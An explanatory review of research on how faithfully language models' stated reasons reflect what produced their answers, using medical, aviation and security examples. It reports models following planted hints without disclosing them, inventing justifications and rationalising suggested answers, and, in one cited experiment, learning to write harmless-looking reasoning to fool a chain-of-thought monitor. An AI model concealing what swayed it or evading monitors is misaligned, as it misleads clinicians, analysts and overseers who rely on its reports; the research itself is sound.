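# The limits of explaining large language models' decisions in medicine, aviation and cybersecurity

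## What does it mean to explain a language model's decision?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Patients ask them about symptoms, aviation safety staff use them to sort incident reports, and security teams use them to read alerts from company networks. The models usually give reasons with their answers, and these reasons tend to read well, citing relevant evidence in the vocabulary of the field as a competent colleague would.

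A reader naturally assumes that a model's explanation of its answer describes how the model reached it. The explanation may do so only in part or not at all, and this is hard to notice because everything it says about the patient or the network can be correct even when its account of the model is wrong.

### From prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A 200-word answer takes a few hundred repetitions of this process.

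Most current models do this calculation with a network design called the Transformer, which Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out in outline. The network turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies these lists by three tables of learned numbers, called weights, to get a "query", a "key" and a "value" for every token, and then combines them in a step known as self-attention:

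Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a query. Comparing one token's query with the keys gives a row of scores. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the token's new list of numbers, a row of Z, is the weighted average of the values. This is how the numbers for "pressure" can reflect the word "blood" just before it. A model stacks many such layers, with further arithmetic in between.

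A language model uses the same formula for every question. Its weights determine whether it passes medical exams or produces gibberish, and no engineer wrote them. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts billions of weights towards values that would have predicted the text better. Someone who searches the code for the rule that sent a patient to the emergency department will therefore find matrix multiplication instead. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) contrast this with a decision tree, an older kind of model in which every branching point is a rule that a person can read, such as "systolic pressure below 90". Nobody can read the meaning of a neural network's layer in the same way.

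Developers also struggle to explain their own models' decisions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's Claude models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Computer Weekly quoted the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that even developers often find it difficult to predict why general-purpose models behave as they do.

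### Where an explanation can come from

The code contains no rule to read out, so people have to find explanations another way. The easiest is to ask the model why it gave its answer. Its reply is called a self-explanation. The model generates this reply token by token, just as it generated the answer, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Plausible to Actionable* that it does so without access to any information about the process behind its prediction.

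A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, sometimes hidden from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes out Pythagoras' theorem, calculates the third side as 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Such text is more likely to be the real reasoning than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses each step as part of the input for the next. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, but adds that if a system does not reason through such text, any chain of thought we extract plays no role.

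A step in a model's written reasoning can influence the answer, but it may not have done so in a particular case. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle question, the model may answer 32 cm without mentioning the line. Researchers often overlook this. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text is a true account of the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

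A post hoc explanation is produced after the decision. It can be a self-explanation that the model writes after its answer, but the term more often refers to the output of a separate method. Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and can highlight the influential words in a text. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers from commercial chatbots, points out that the highlighting shows which features had the most influence but not what the model had learned to associate with them.

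The remaining option is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal activity and weights. Anthropic's researchers used it to follow how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel, one producing a rough total and the other the exact last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but doesn't match the calculations they had found.

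Researchers can also look inside a model with a simpler tool called a probe, a small classifier they train to read a piece of information, such as a patient's sex, from the model's internal activity. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model can encode information it does not use, so a successful probe does not show that the information influenced the model's decision.

### Faithful and plausible

The terms for this mismatch come largely from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. An explanation can be one without the other. They suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing rationale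 and believes that it describes how the model reached its prediction.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a hospital example of the same thing. They gave several models an exam question about a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice with a blood pressure of 88/55 and a pulse of 55. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses more fluids and then meals. The models had to say how best to manage her condition in the long term. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment. These are medically sound reasons, since a doctor who suspected anorexia would look at both.

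The researchers then removed one piece of information at a time, collected fifty answers to each version and estimated how far the answers shifted, on a scale where zero means no shift. Removing the vital signs gave 0.07, and removing the refusal gave 0.10. Removing her mental status on arrival had the largest effect, 0.32, yet the explanations never mentioned it. Such estimates are rough for a single question. The overall score, a correlation between what shifted the answers and what the explanations cited, was −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.22 would make the explanations a weak guide to what affected the answers.

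An ablation removes part of an input, a reasoning text or a network to see whether the answer changes. A counterfactual is a version of the input with one or a few details changed for the same purpose. Matton and colleagues illustrate counterfactuals with two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the sexes were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations in either case mentioned gender.

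In the nursing example, the explanation leaves out a factor that influenced the decision. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call this incompleteness in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, and distinguish it from the opposite failing, citing factors that had no influence. Citing such factors seems common in medicine. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 exam questions and found that removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed its answer only 23.3% of the time.

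In that figure, a reason counts as used only if removing it changes the answer. In one case, GPT-4o-mini's explanation identified DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed the answer but removing the facial signs did not, so Bolla and colleagues count the facial signs as cited but unused. But a doctor who had weighed both findings might also have kept the diagnosis on the strength of the heart defect alone. A reason that the test counts as unused may therefore still have played a part in the answer. Bolla and colleagues describe it as a test of outputs, not of internal mechanism.

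Jacovi and Goldberg reject having experts judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, even though the highlights don't show how the system decided.

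Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into testable conditions. The stated steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them and not on some unstated reason, and the text must disclose every critical factor. They also ask for valid logic, though less strictly, since an accurate account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning. No explanation method is likely to meet these conditions on every input, because explanations simplify. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful.

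"Faithful" has another meaning in work on systems that answer from supplied documents, where it describes an answer that sticks to those documents. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested this by replacing the name of the treatment in reports of real clinical trials, in some versions with a poison such as mustard gas. The nine models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence. They were dangerously faithful to the documents, but this doesn't show whether their stated reasons match what produced their answers. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, use the term in a similar way for a rationale that agrees with clinical guidelines, a standard the explanations in the cheerleader's case could have met.

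### Who needs the explanation, and for what

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader has to do. Mesinovic and colleagues observe that an explanation satisfying a machine-learning expert may be useless to a nurse practitioner or a regulator.

The operator has to accept or reject an output immediately, with a patient in the room or a queue of alerts on the screen. A reason helps if the operator can check it quickly against the evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore propose that clinicians evaluate a self-explanation as an argument, not as an account of the model's reasoning. However, a doctor can look up a blood pressure that the explanation cites but cannot question a factor that it leaves out. The reader's expertise also matters, because technical terms may persuade a layperson to accept an argument that a doctor would recognise as flawed.

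The person affected, such as a patient who did not get a referral or an employee locked out of an account, needs to know what decided the case and what would have changed it. An unfaithful explanation directly harms this person because it leads them to contest the wrong point.

The assessor approves the system before anyone relies on it, and so must judge cases that have not yet arisen. One convincing explanation helps very little with this. The assessor needs to know how often explanations of this kind are faithful across the system's intended use, or needs some other kind of evidence. Regulators in different fields also mean different things by explainability.

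Afolabi and colleagues think that patients asking commercial chatbots for advice may be both the most widespread and the least supervised use of language models in medicine. A persuasive rationale for a wrong answer can keep someone at home who should be in hospital. Spurious reasons also do harm when the answer is correct, because they erode the trust of clinicians who notice them.

In aviation, researchers and safety analysts have begun to use language models to sort and summarise the incident reports that pilots and controllers file. If a model attributes a series of events to fatigue and gives reasons that had little to do with its choice, investigators may spend months studying crew rosters while a faulty procedure stays in use. Barez and colleagues describe a similar danger with a hypothetical self-driving car. Its vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign,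 and the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", so the engineers look for the wrong fault.

Security teams use assistants such as Microsoft's Security Copilot to summarise alerts and suggest what to do next. Suppose the assistant labels a login as harmless and cites the employee's travel plans, but its answer actually depended on a familiar-looking device name. The analyst confirms the travel plans and closes the alert. If an attacker had copied the device name, they would now be inside the network, and the explanation would have led the analyst to check the travel plans instead of the device.

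## Why can a model's stated reasons differ from what produced its answer?

A security assistant can cite an employee's travel plans when a device name determined its answer, even if the software hasn't malfunctioned. The model produces the explanation through further calculation, which may not resemble the calculation that produced the answer. Several features of how these models work and how developers train them can make the stated reasons differ from what produced the answer.

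### An explanation is more generated text

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the input contains the question, the answer and the request for a reason. Because the answer is already there, the model is likely to argue for it, whether or not it is right. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers steered models towards wrong answers and the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers too.

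The network keeps the numbers it computed for earlier tokens, so some information about the original calculation could in principle reach the explanation. But ordinary training on text includes no check that it does.

In Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, researchers traced the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable property of the text. The chain of features behind the rough total led from "add something near 57" to "add something near 36 to something near 60", and then to "the sum is near 92". In the chain behind the last digit, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining a total near 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

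The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume in a citation, which requires the same sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature affects the output.

The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where the model described carrying the one. They found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, where people carry the one, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its sums come out right. Medical textbooks and case reports similarly contain much orderly diagnostic reasoning, and a model that has learned to write this way can do so however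 it reached a diagnosis.

A model can write a chain of thought to fit an answer it already has, even though the chain appears before the answer. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly, and told it that a person had worked the answer out as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and tracing its internal calculation showed that it had got this figure by working backwards from the 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps changed to reach those instead. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, the written steps matched the internal calculation and the suggestion did not change the result.

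### Training rewards reasons that people like

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgements of its responses. A second program, the reward model, scores each response in place of a human judge, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) examines how this affects explanations, and uses the term "CoT hacking" for misleading reasoning that earns a high score. A reward model that receives only the response cannot check whether the stated reasoning matches the calculation that produced the answer. A convincing false explanation can therefore score as well as a true one, or better if the true one sounds worse. For example, if a model based its diagnosis on a suggestion in the referral letter, saying so would be less impressive than discussing the blood results.

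In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested whether honest accounts score worse. They collected responses in which a cue, such as a professor's opinion, had changed the model's answer, including some that admitted this and some that did not. GPT-4o, standing in for a reward model, preferred the responses that left the cue out 63% of the time for a Gemini reasoning model and 71% for a Qwen model. Some prompts contained an instruction that might have counted against an admission, but the preference also appeared with cues that had no such instruction. Choosing the shorter response also favoured unfaithful ones. The researchers had no access to the reward models that companies used, so the experiment shows that pressure against honest accounts is plausible, but not how far it shaped any particular product.

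*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same pressure applies to the step-by-step text that an ordinary model writes on request. Developers can make the problem worse by penalising bad reasoning directly. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out the harmful strategy.

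Users often see only the final answer, which may leave out more than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined cases where open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning text but not in the visible answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, the model may therefore agree and give supporting reasons.

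### Many calculations, one line of prose

The model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59, and most answers probably involve many more. Barez and colleagues argue that one sequence of sentences can describe at most one path. In their example, 24 ÷ 3, a chain of thought might describe counting how many threes go into 24. Inside the model, different components may simultaneously be recalling the answer as a fact, matching the numbers to the 8 times table and doing the division. A readable explanation describes one of these processes and leaves out the others, including any that affected the answer.

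Parallel paths also make it hard to tell whether a stated reason mattered. Researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. When one route is blocked, another can take over, which researchers call the Hydra effect. A step like this fails Barez and colleagues' test of relevance, though it may still have contributed to the answer, like the facial signs in the DiGeorge case. They acknowledge that much of the evidence on parallel paths comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, but they expect the problem to persist in larger ones because the basic design is the same.

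Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this shows less than it seems to. Any narrative of a widely distributed calculation has to compress it, and they say an incomplete account is not necessarily unfaithful. Barez and colleagues now partly agree. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they use "lossy, not false" to describe a chain of thought that leaves out an internal shortcut.

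If an explanation of a diagnosis cites a blood result, leaving out a second way the model used that result does the reader little harm, but leaving out a factor that changed the answer, such as the patient's sex, is far more serious.

### The answer may come before the reasoning ends

A model can also settle on an answer early and go on writing as if it were still deciding. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly test recall across 57 subjects, and from GPQA-Diamond, which require multi-step reasoning in graduate-level science. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final choice, both with a probe trained on the model's internal activity and by cutting the chain off and making the model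 answer at once. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, much earlier than Gemini could from the text. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers then compared how quickly the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose along the chain. A difference near zero means the answer becomes clear in the text about as fast as it forms inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some mismatch remained on the harder GPQA questions.

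One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. A probe can pick up information that a model does not use, but the forced answers, which do not rely on a probe, agree with the probe's results.

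Some of the visible deliberation was real. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where the text mentioned a difference between two versions of the programming language. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking were less than half as frequent in chains where confidence stayed high throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between the timing of these passages and changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader cannot assume the answer changed at a particular "wait".

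Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the change more precisely by cutting chains of thought after every sentence, making the model answer, and recording its confidence. They call the sentence that raised confidence the most the commitment boundary. When gpt-oss-20b worked on maths problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. A Gemma 4 model often reached the boundary after only 13–23% of its reasoning text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The researchers had excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so the early part of these chains did help.

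Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they made the same change after it. Much of the text after the boundary was hedging and rechecking. They consider such text to have little or no influence, which is slightly too strong, since altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers. Even so, a clinician who reads "let me reconsider the alternatives" in a model's reasoning has little reason to assume that the alternatives were still open.

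### Asking for reasons can change the answer

Asking a model to explain its answer may also change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation requires the decision to be separate from the explaining, and they cite studies in which asking for an explanation affected accuracy, sometimes for the worse. Chains of thought can also affect accuracy. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys tasks on which models do worse when they write out their reasoning, and others on which a direct answer is about as good.

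Suppose a hospital's triage software outputs only a category, and an auditor reruns a disputed case with the added instruction "explain your reasoning". The model then explains a new decision, made from a different prompt. That explanation is of little use for the original case if the category has changed, and even if it hasn't, the model may have reached it another way. The auditor could instead ask for reasons after the original answer, which keeps that answer unchanged but encourages the model to justify it.

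### When the written steps do part of the work

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, but they distinguish between degrees of failure. Reasoning that argues for an answer someone planted in the prompt is actively misleading. In another case, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. The answer is right, and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency. Readers can detect a hidden shortcut, like the one in the addition example, only by examining the model's internal workings.

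Barez and colleagues recommend testing chains of thought before relying on them as explanations, while still using them for communication and monitoring. In the 2025 version of their paper, they consider the objection that a textbook explanation helps a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases. They agree that such an explanation is useful but warn that it can encourage too much trust and hide systematic bias.

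Their case is weakest where a model cannot solve the problem without writing out intermediate steps. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it must produce a token. Some problems need more sequential steps as they get longer. For example, to track a ball hidden under one of several cups through a long series of swaps, you have to know the result of each swap before applying the next. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, theory implies that a standard Transformer cannot solve such problems at every length in a single pass. Writing out the steps gets around this limit because the model reads each one back as input.

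In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that a model can do without readable intermediate steps. If this depth is low, the model has to write out long reasoning in its text. The depth depends on the model's design. DiffusionGemma, for example, refines a block of text over many passes instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot interpret what it carries from one pass to the next, and at 1.1 times if they can.

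Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's written steps affect its answer. They took correct chains of thought from the small model Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Human annotators who checked a random sample found lower rates of 0%, 15% and 24% respectively. In multi-step arithmetic, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

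A Llama model showed the same pattern. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed errors much less often, and its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty. Jia and Mu tested only models with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

However, a step can influence the answer without being necessary. Among the exam subjects, Gemma followed errors least in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most in "global facts" (53.7%), which mainly tests recall of statistics about the world. Such questions need little step-by-step calculation, so the model may have followed the false step because it was unsure of the answer. Even necessary steps can be an incomplete account, because a model may rely on its written reasoning and also use processes that never appear in it, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes.

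### Which professional tasks need written steps?

These experiments used exam questions and puzzles, so applying their results to professional work is an inference. The table sorts some typical tasks by whether a capable model could probably answer immediately.

| Field | Probably answerable without written steps | Written steps probably do part of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Recognising a textbook set of symptoms; assigning a triage category | Calculating a dose from weight, kidney function and previous doses |
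| Aviation | Labelling an incident report by probable cause | Reconstructing the order of events from several conflicting reports |
| Cybersecurity | Labelling a familiar phishing email or a routine alert | Following an intruder's movements through the logs of many machines |

The tasks in the middle column are quick and frequent, and staff have little time to examine each explanation. They are also the tasks where the explanation is least likely to have influenced the answer. More tasks will probably fall into that column as models get stronger. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe could read the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in its smaller versions, and Jia and Mu's results depended on how hard a task was for the model. However, Scalena and colleagues found that the model family had a stronger effect than the task on how much reasoning came after the answer had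 settled, so difficulty is not a complete guide.

Checking the written steps is more worthwhile for tasks in the right-hand column. A pharmacist can check a dose calculation line by line, and a mistake in it may well have affected the result. But the model may have chosen the drug before it wrote anything, and the calculation gives no reason for that choice.

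## Do models disclose what swayed their answers?

When a model justifies a diagnosis with blood results, a doctor reading the explanation cannot tell whether the model took the diagnosis from the referral letter instead. Researchers get around this problem with hint tests, in which they add a cue to a question themselves, check whether the model follows it, and then check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

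### How a hint test works

The procedure that Young (2026) used in *Lie to Me* is typical:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random and ask the question again with a hint that points to it, such as a sentence attributing that answer to a Stanford professor.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
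4. For those cases only, have a grader decide whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young calls the result a faithfulness rate, but "disclosure rate" describes it better:

disclosure rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

If a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 25%. The calculation excludes the other 60 answers because the hint did not change them, so there was no influence to disclose.

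The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the researcher has good evidence of why the answer changed, which a doctor or an auditor normally lacks. The evidence is not conclusive, because Young asked each version of a question only once, and a model undecided between options may switch after any change in wording, sometimes to the hinted option by chance.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of adding biasing features to reasoning tasks and checking whether models mention them. Models rarely mentioned these features, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, even when the features changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models that write out long reasoning before answering. When a hint influenced the answer,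 Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar result for arithmetic problems where 75% of the hints in training were correct. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints more often but still rarely mentioned them. A clinical model could pick up the same habit from referral letters, since the diagnoses suggested in them are usually right.

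### What twelve open-weight models disclosed

Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer, so their effects can be compared. The average share of answers that a hint changed ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

The five text hints influenced 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as grader, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

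DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young gives three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the company hosting the model may have updated it, and the graders applied different criteria. One of the new hints was an instruction to use the information, and a model is probably more likely to mention an instruction than an implicit cue.

### The rate depends on the grader

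The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the grader. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three graders over the same 10,276 answers. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a rate of 74.4%. Passing the cases the search had missed to a panel of three language models raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

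| Hint | What the model read | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A data tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
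| Leaked key | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The graders disagree most about cases where a professor suggests an answer. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as disclosure, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. There were 883 professor cases that only the phrase search and panel accepted, and 2 that only Claude Sonnet 4 accepted.

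Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one is more useful to someone who needs to know what changed the answer. In all of these cases the model had chosen a different option before it saw the hint, so "I also arrive at B" is misleading even though the professor's name appears. However, no human checked the labels, so nobody knows how many of the stricter grader's decisions were wrong.

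The choice of grader can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A hospital choosing a model for its openness about what swayed its answers could therefore pick a different one depending on the grader.

By the stricter count, models disclosed using a leaked answer key much more often than deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer. Young suggests this may be because training encourages models to point out ethical violations. Doctors' prompts rarely contain leaked answer keys, but they do mention a colleague's opinion or a diagnosis from a previous visit. The overall average may therefore overstate how often models disclose what influenced them in medicine.

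### The reasoning text and the answer on the screen

These rates describe the reasoning text, which many products hide or shorten. In *Lie to Me*, Young also searched both the reasoning and the final answers for keywords related to the hints. Averaged over the 12 models, these keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

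A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 influenced cases by where the keywords appeared. Young found them only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer therefore reveals many more influences, but still misses some.

In most of the cases behind GPT-OSS-120B's 0.0%, the model's whole answer was a single letter, so the figure is weaker evidence of systematic concealment than it looks. An answer like "B" doesn't tell the reader about the hint, but it gives no false reasons either. The model did sometimes plan what to leave out. In one reasoning text, it wrote that it would not state that option D was false, "to avoid confusion".

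Invented reasons are worse. Young describes a medical example in which a question about diabetes came with a hint pointing to the claim that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits block their urinary catheters. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. But its visible answer gave the hinted claim and justified it with an argument that appeared nowhere in the reasoning, that diabetics produce more dilute urine with fewer minerals. A reader of the answer alone would have no reason to suspect that the reasoning had first supported another option.

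The keyword counts are rough because some keywords are common in ordinary reasoning, such as "consistent" for the earlier-answer hint and "source" for metadata. A text of several thousand words is more likely to contain them by accident than a short answer, so the true gap between the two texts may be smaller. About 6.5% of the responses also hit a length limit, which may have cut off an acknowledgement in the answer.

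### A hint test on commercial chatbots

Afolabi and colleagues tested products that patients actually consult. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the hint test they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. These were the results when the hint was wrong:

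| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed wrong hints about as often when it acknowledged them (41 of 51) as when it did not (39 of 49). The acknowledgement is still useful, because a doctor who learns that an answer rests on a hint can discount it. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations contained no such warning.

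When the hint was correct, none of the models, including Claude, acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* cites a similar experiment with logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The omission often matters little, since the models would have answered most of these questions correctly without the hint. Still, a doctor who has seen Claude mention an incorrect hint cannot conclude that no hint affected an answer just because Claude didn't mention one.

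Some features of the design probably increased the effect. The hint was a flat statement in the prompt, and Afolabi and colleagues concede that models trained to follow instructions might be expected to follow it. The explanations were also only two to four sentences long, which left little room for an admission. The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones, although the search agreed with human judgement in every case they checked. They examined only the explanation a user would see, not the reasoning text, where Young found far more acknowledgements.

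### Does the cited evidence affect the answer?

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on the evidence they cited. They asked the models for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. The answer changed for 10% of the steps with ChatGPT, 12% with Claude and 11% with Gemini.

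This procedure removes a passage from the question rather than a step from the reasoning, and the question may give the same information elsewhere. One question described a six-month-old boy with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A model cited "recurrent bacterial infections", among other findings. After the researchers redacted those words, the next sentence still mentioned hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". The hair and the blood cells also pointed to the same rare immune disorder, so they could support the diagnosis without the infections, as in the DiGeorge case.

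Afolabi and colleagues describe the 10% as a lower bound because removing one passage at a time cannot reveal the combined effect of several. The low figure means only that single pieces of cited evidence were seldom decisive.

The researchers also compared how often a redaction spoiled a correct answer (the damage rate) with how often it corrected a wrong one (the rescue rate). The damage and rescue rates were 5% and 31% for ChatGPT, 11% and 14% for Claude, and 9% and 22% for Gemini. The researchers take the higher rescue rates as likely, though not definitive, evidence that the models were justifying answers they had reached in another way.

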